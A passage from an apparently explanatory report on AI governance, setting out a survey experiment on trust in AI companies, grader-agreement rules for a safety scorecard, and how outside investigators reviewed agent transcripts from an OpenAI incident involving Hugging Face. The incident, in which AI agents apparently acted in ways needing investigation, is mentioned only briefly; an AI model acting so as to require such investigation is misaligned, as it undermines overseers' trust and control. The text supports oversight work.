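3. The company kept a public promise to publish its test results, or withdrew it.
4. Independent inspectors confirmed this account, or it comes only from the company.

The four choices produce 16 records. Respondents would then answer the same questions on ability, benevolence and integrity. Because each sentence varies independently, researchers can use the whole sample to measure each one's effect. With 2,000 people, about 1,000 would read each version of a given sentence, and the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 4.4 points before weighting.

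If a broken promise lowered confidence in the company's integrity but hardly affected confidence in its ability, that would also be good evidence that the questions measure different things. The experiment would probably exaggerate real effects, since few people ordinarily read a summary of a company's record. It is better for comparing the effects of the four facts than for predicting how much the next scandal will change poll results.

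For the scorecard, at least three graders should mark every company in a domain from the same evidence, without conferring, and give separate grades for documents and conduct. The organiser would publish all the marks with the graders' names removed, along with a measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The six ESG agencies that Berg and colleagues studied reached 0.55. If graders fall below the minimum in a domain, the organiser should publish the range of marks instead of a single letter grade.

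Even perfect agreement would be of limited use if the graders all relied on the company's own account. Outsiders can do more with better access, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. They took no payment and published the terms of their access.

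Those terms also show what outside verification still lacks. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to 7–13 July and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, two of the most important things for a scorecard to grade.

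The Decoder reports that METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. For a scorecard, the inspectors would also need to choose what to examine. They could draw 20 of a company's safety commitments at random and ask for internal proof that it had kept each one. If a company with a long list of commitments had broken 14% of them, a sample of 20 would include none of the broken ones only about 5% of the time. Finding no broken commitments would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the company had broken less than about 14% of them.

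Companies would need some protection, because transcripts and security plans could help thieves or competitors. An independent referee could decide what to remove from a report, and the inspectors could state how much was removed and on which subjects. Some companies would refuse to take part. The scorecard should then list them as "not verified" beside their ordinary grades, because a refusal does not prove bad practice, but readers should know that nobody has checked.
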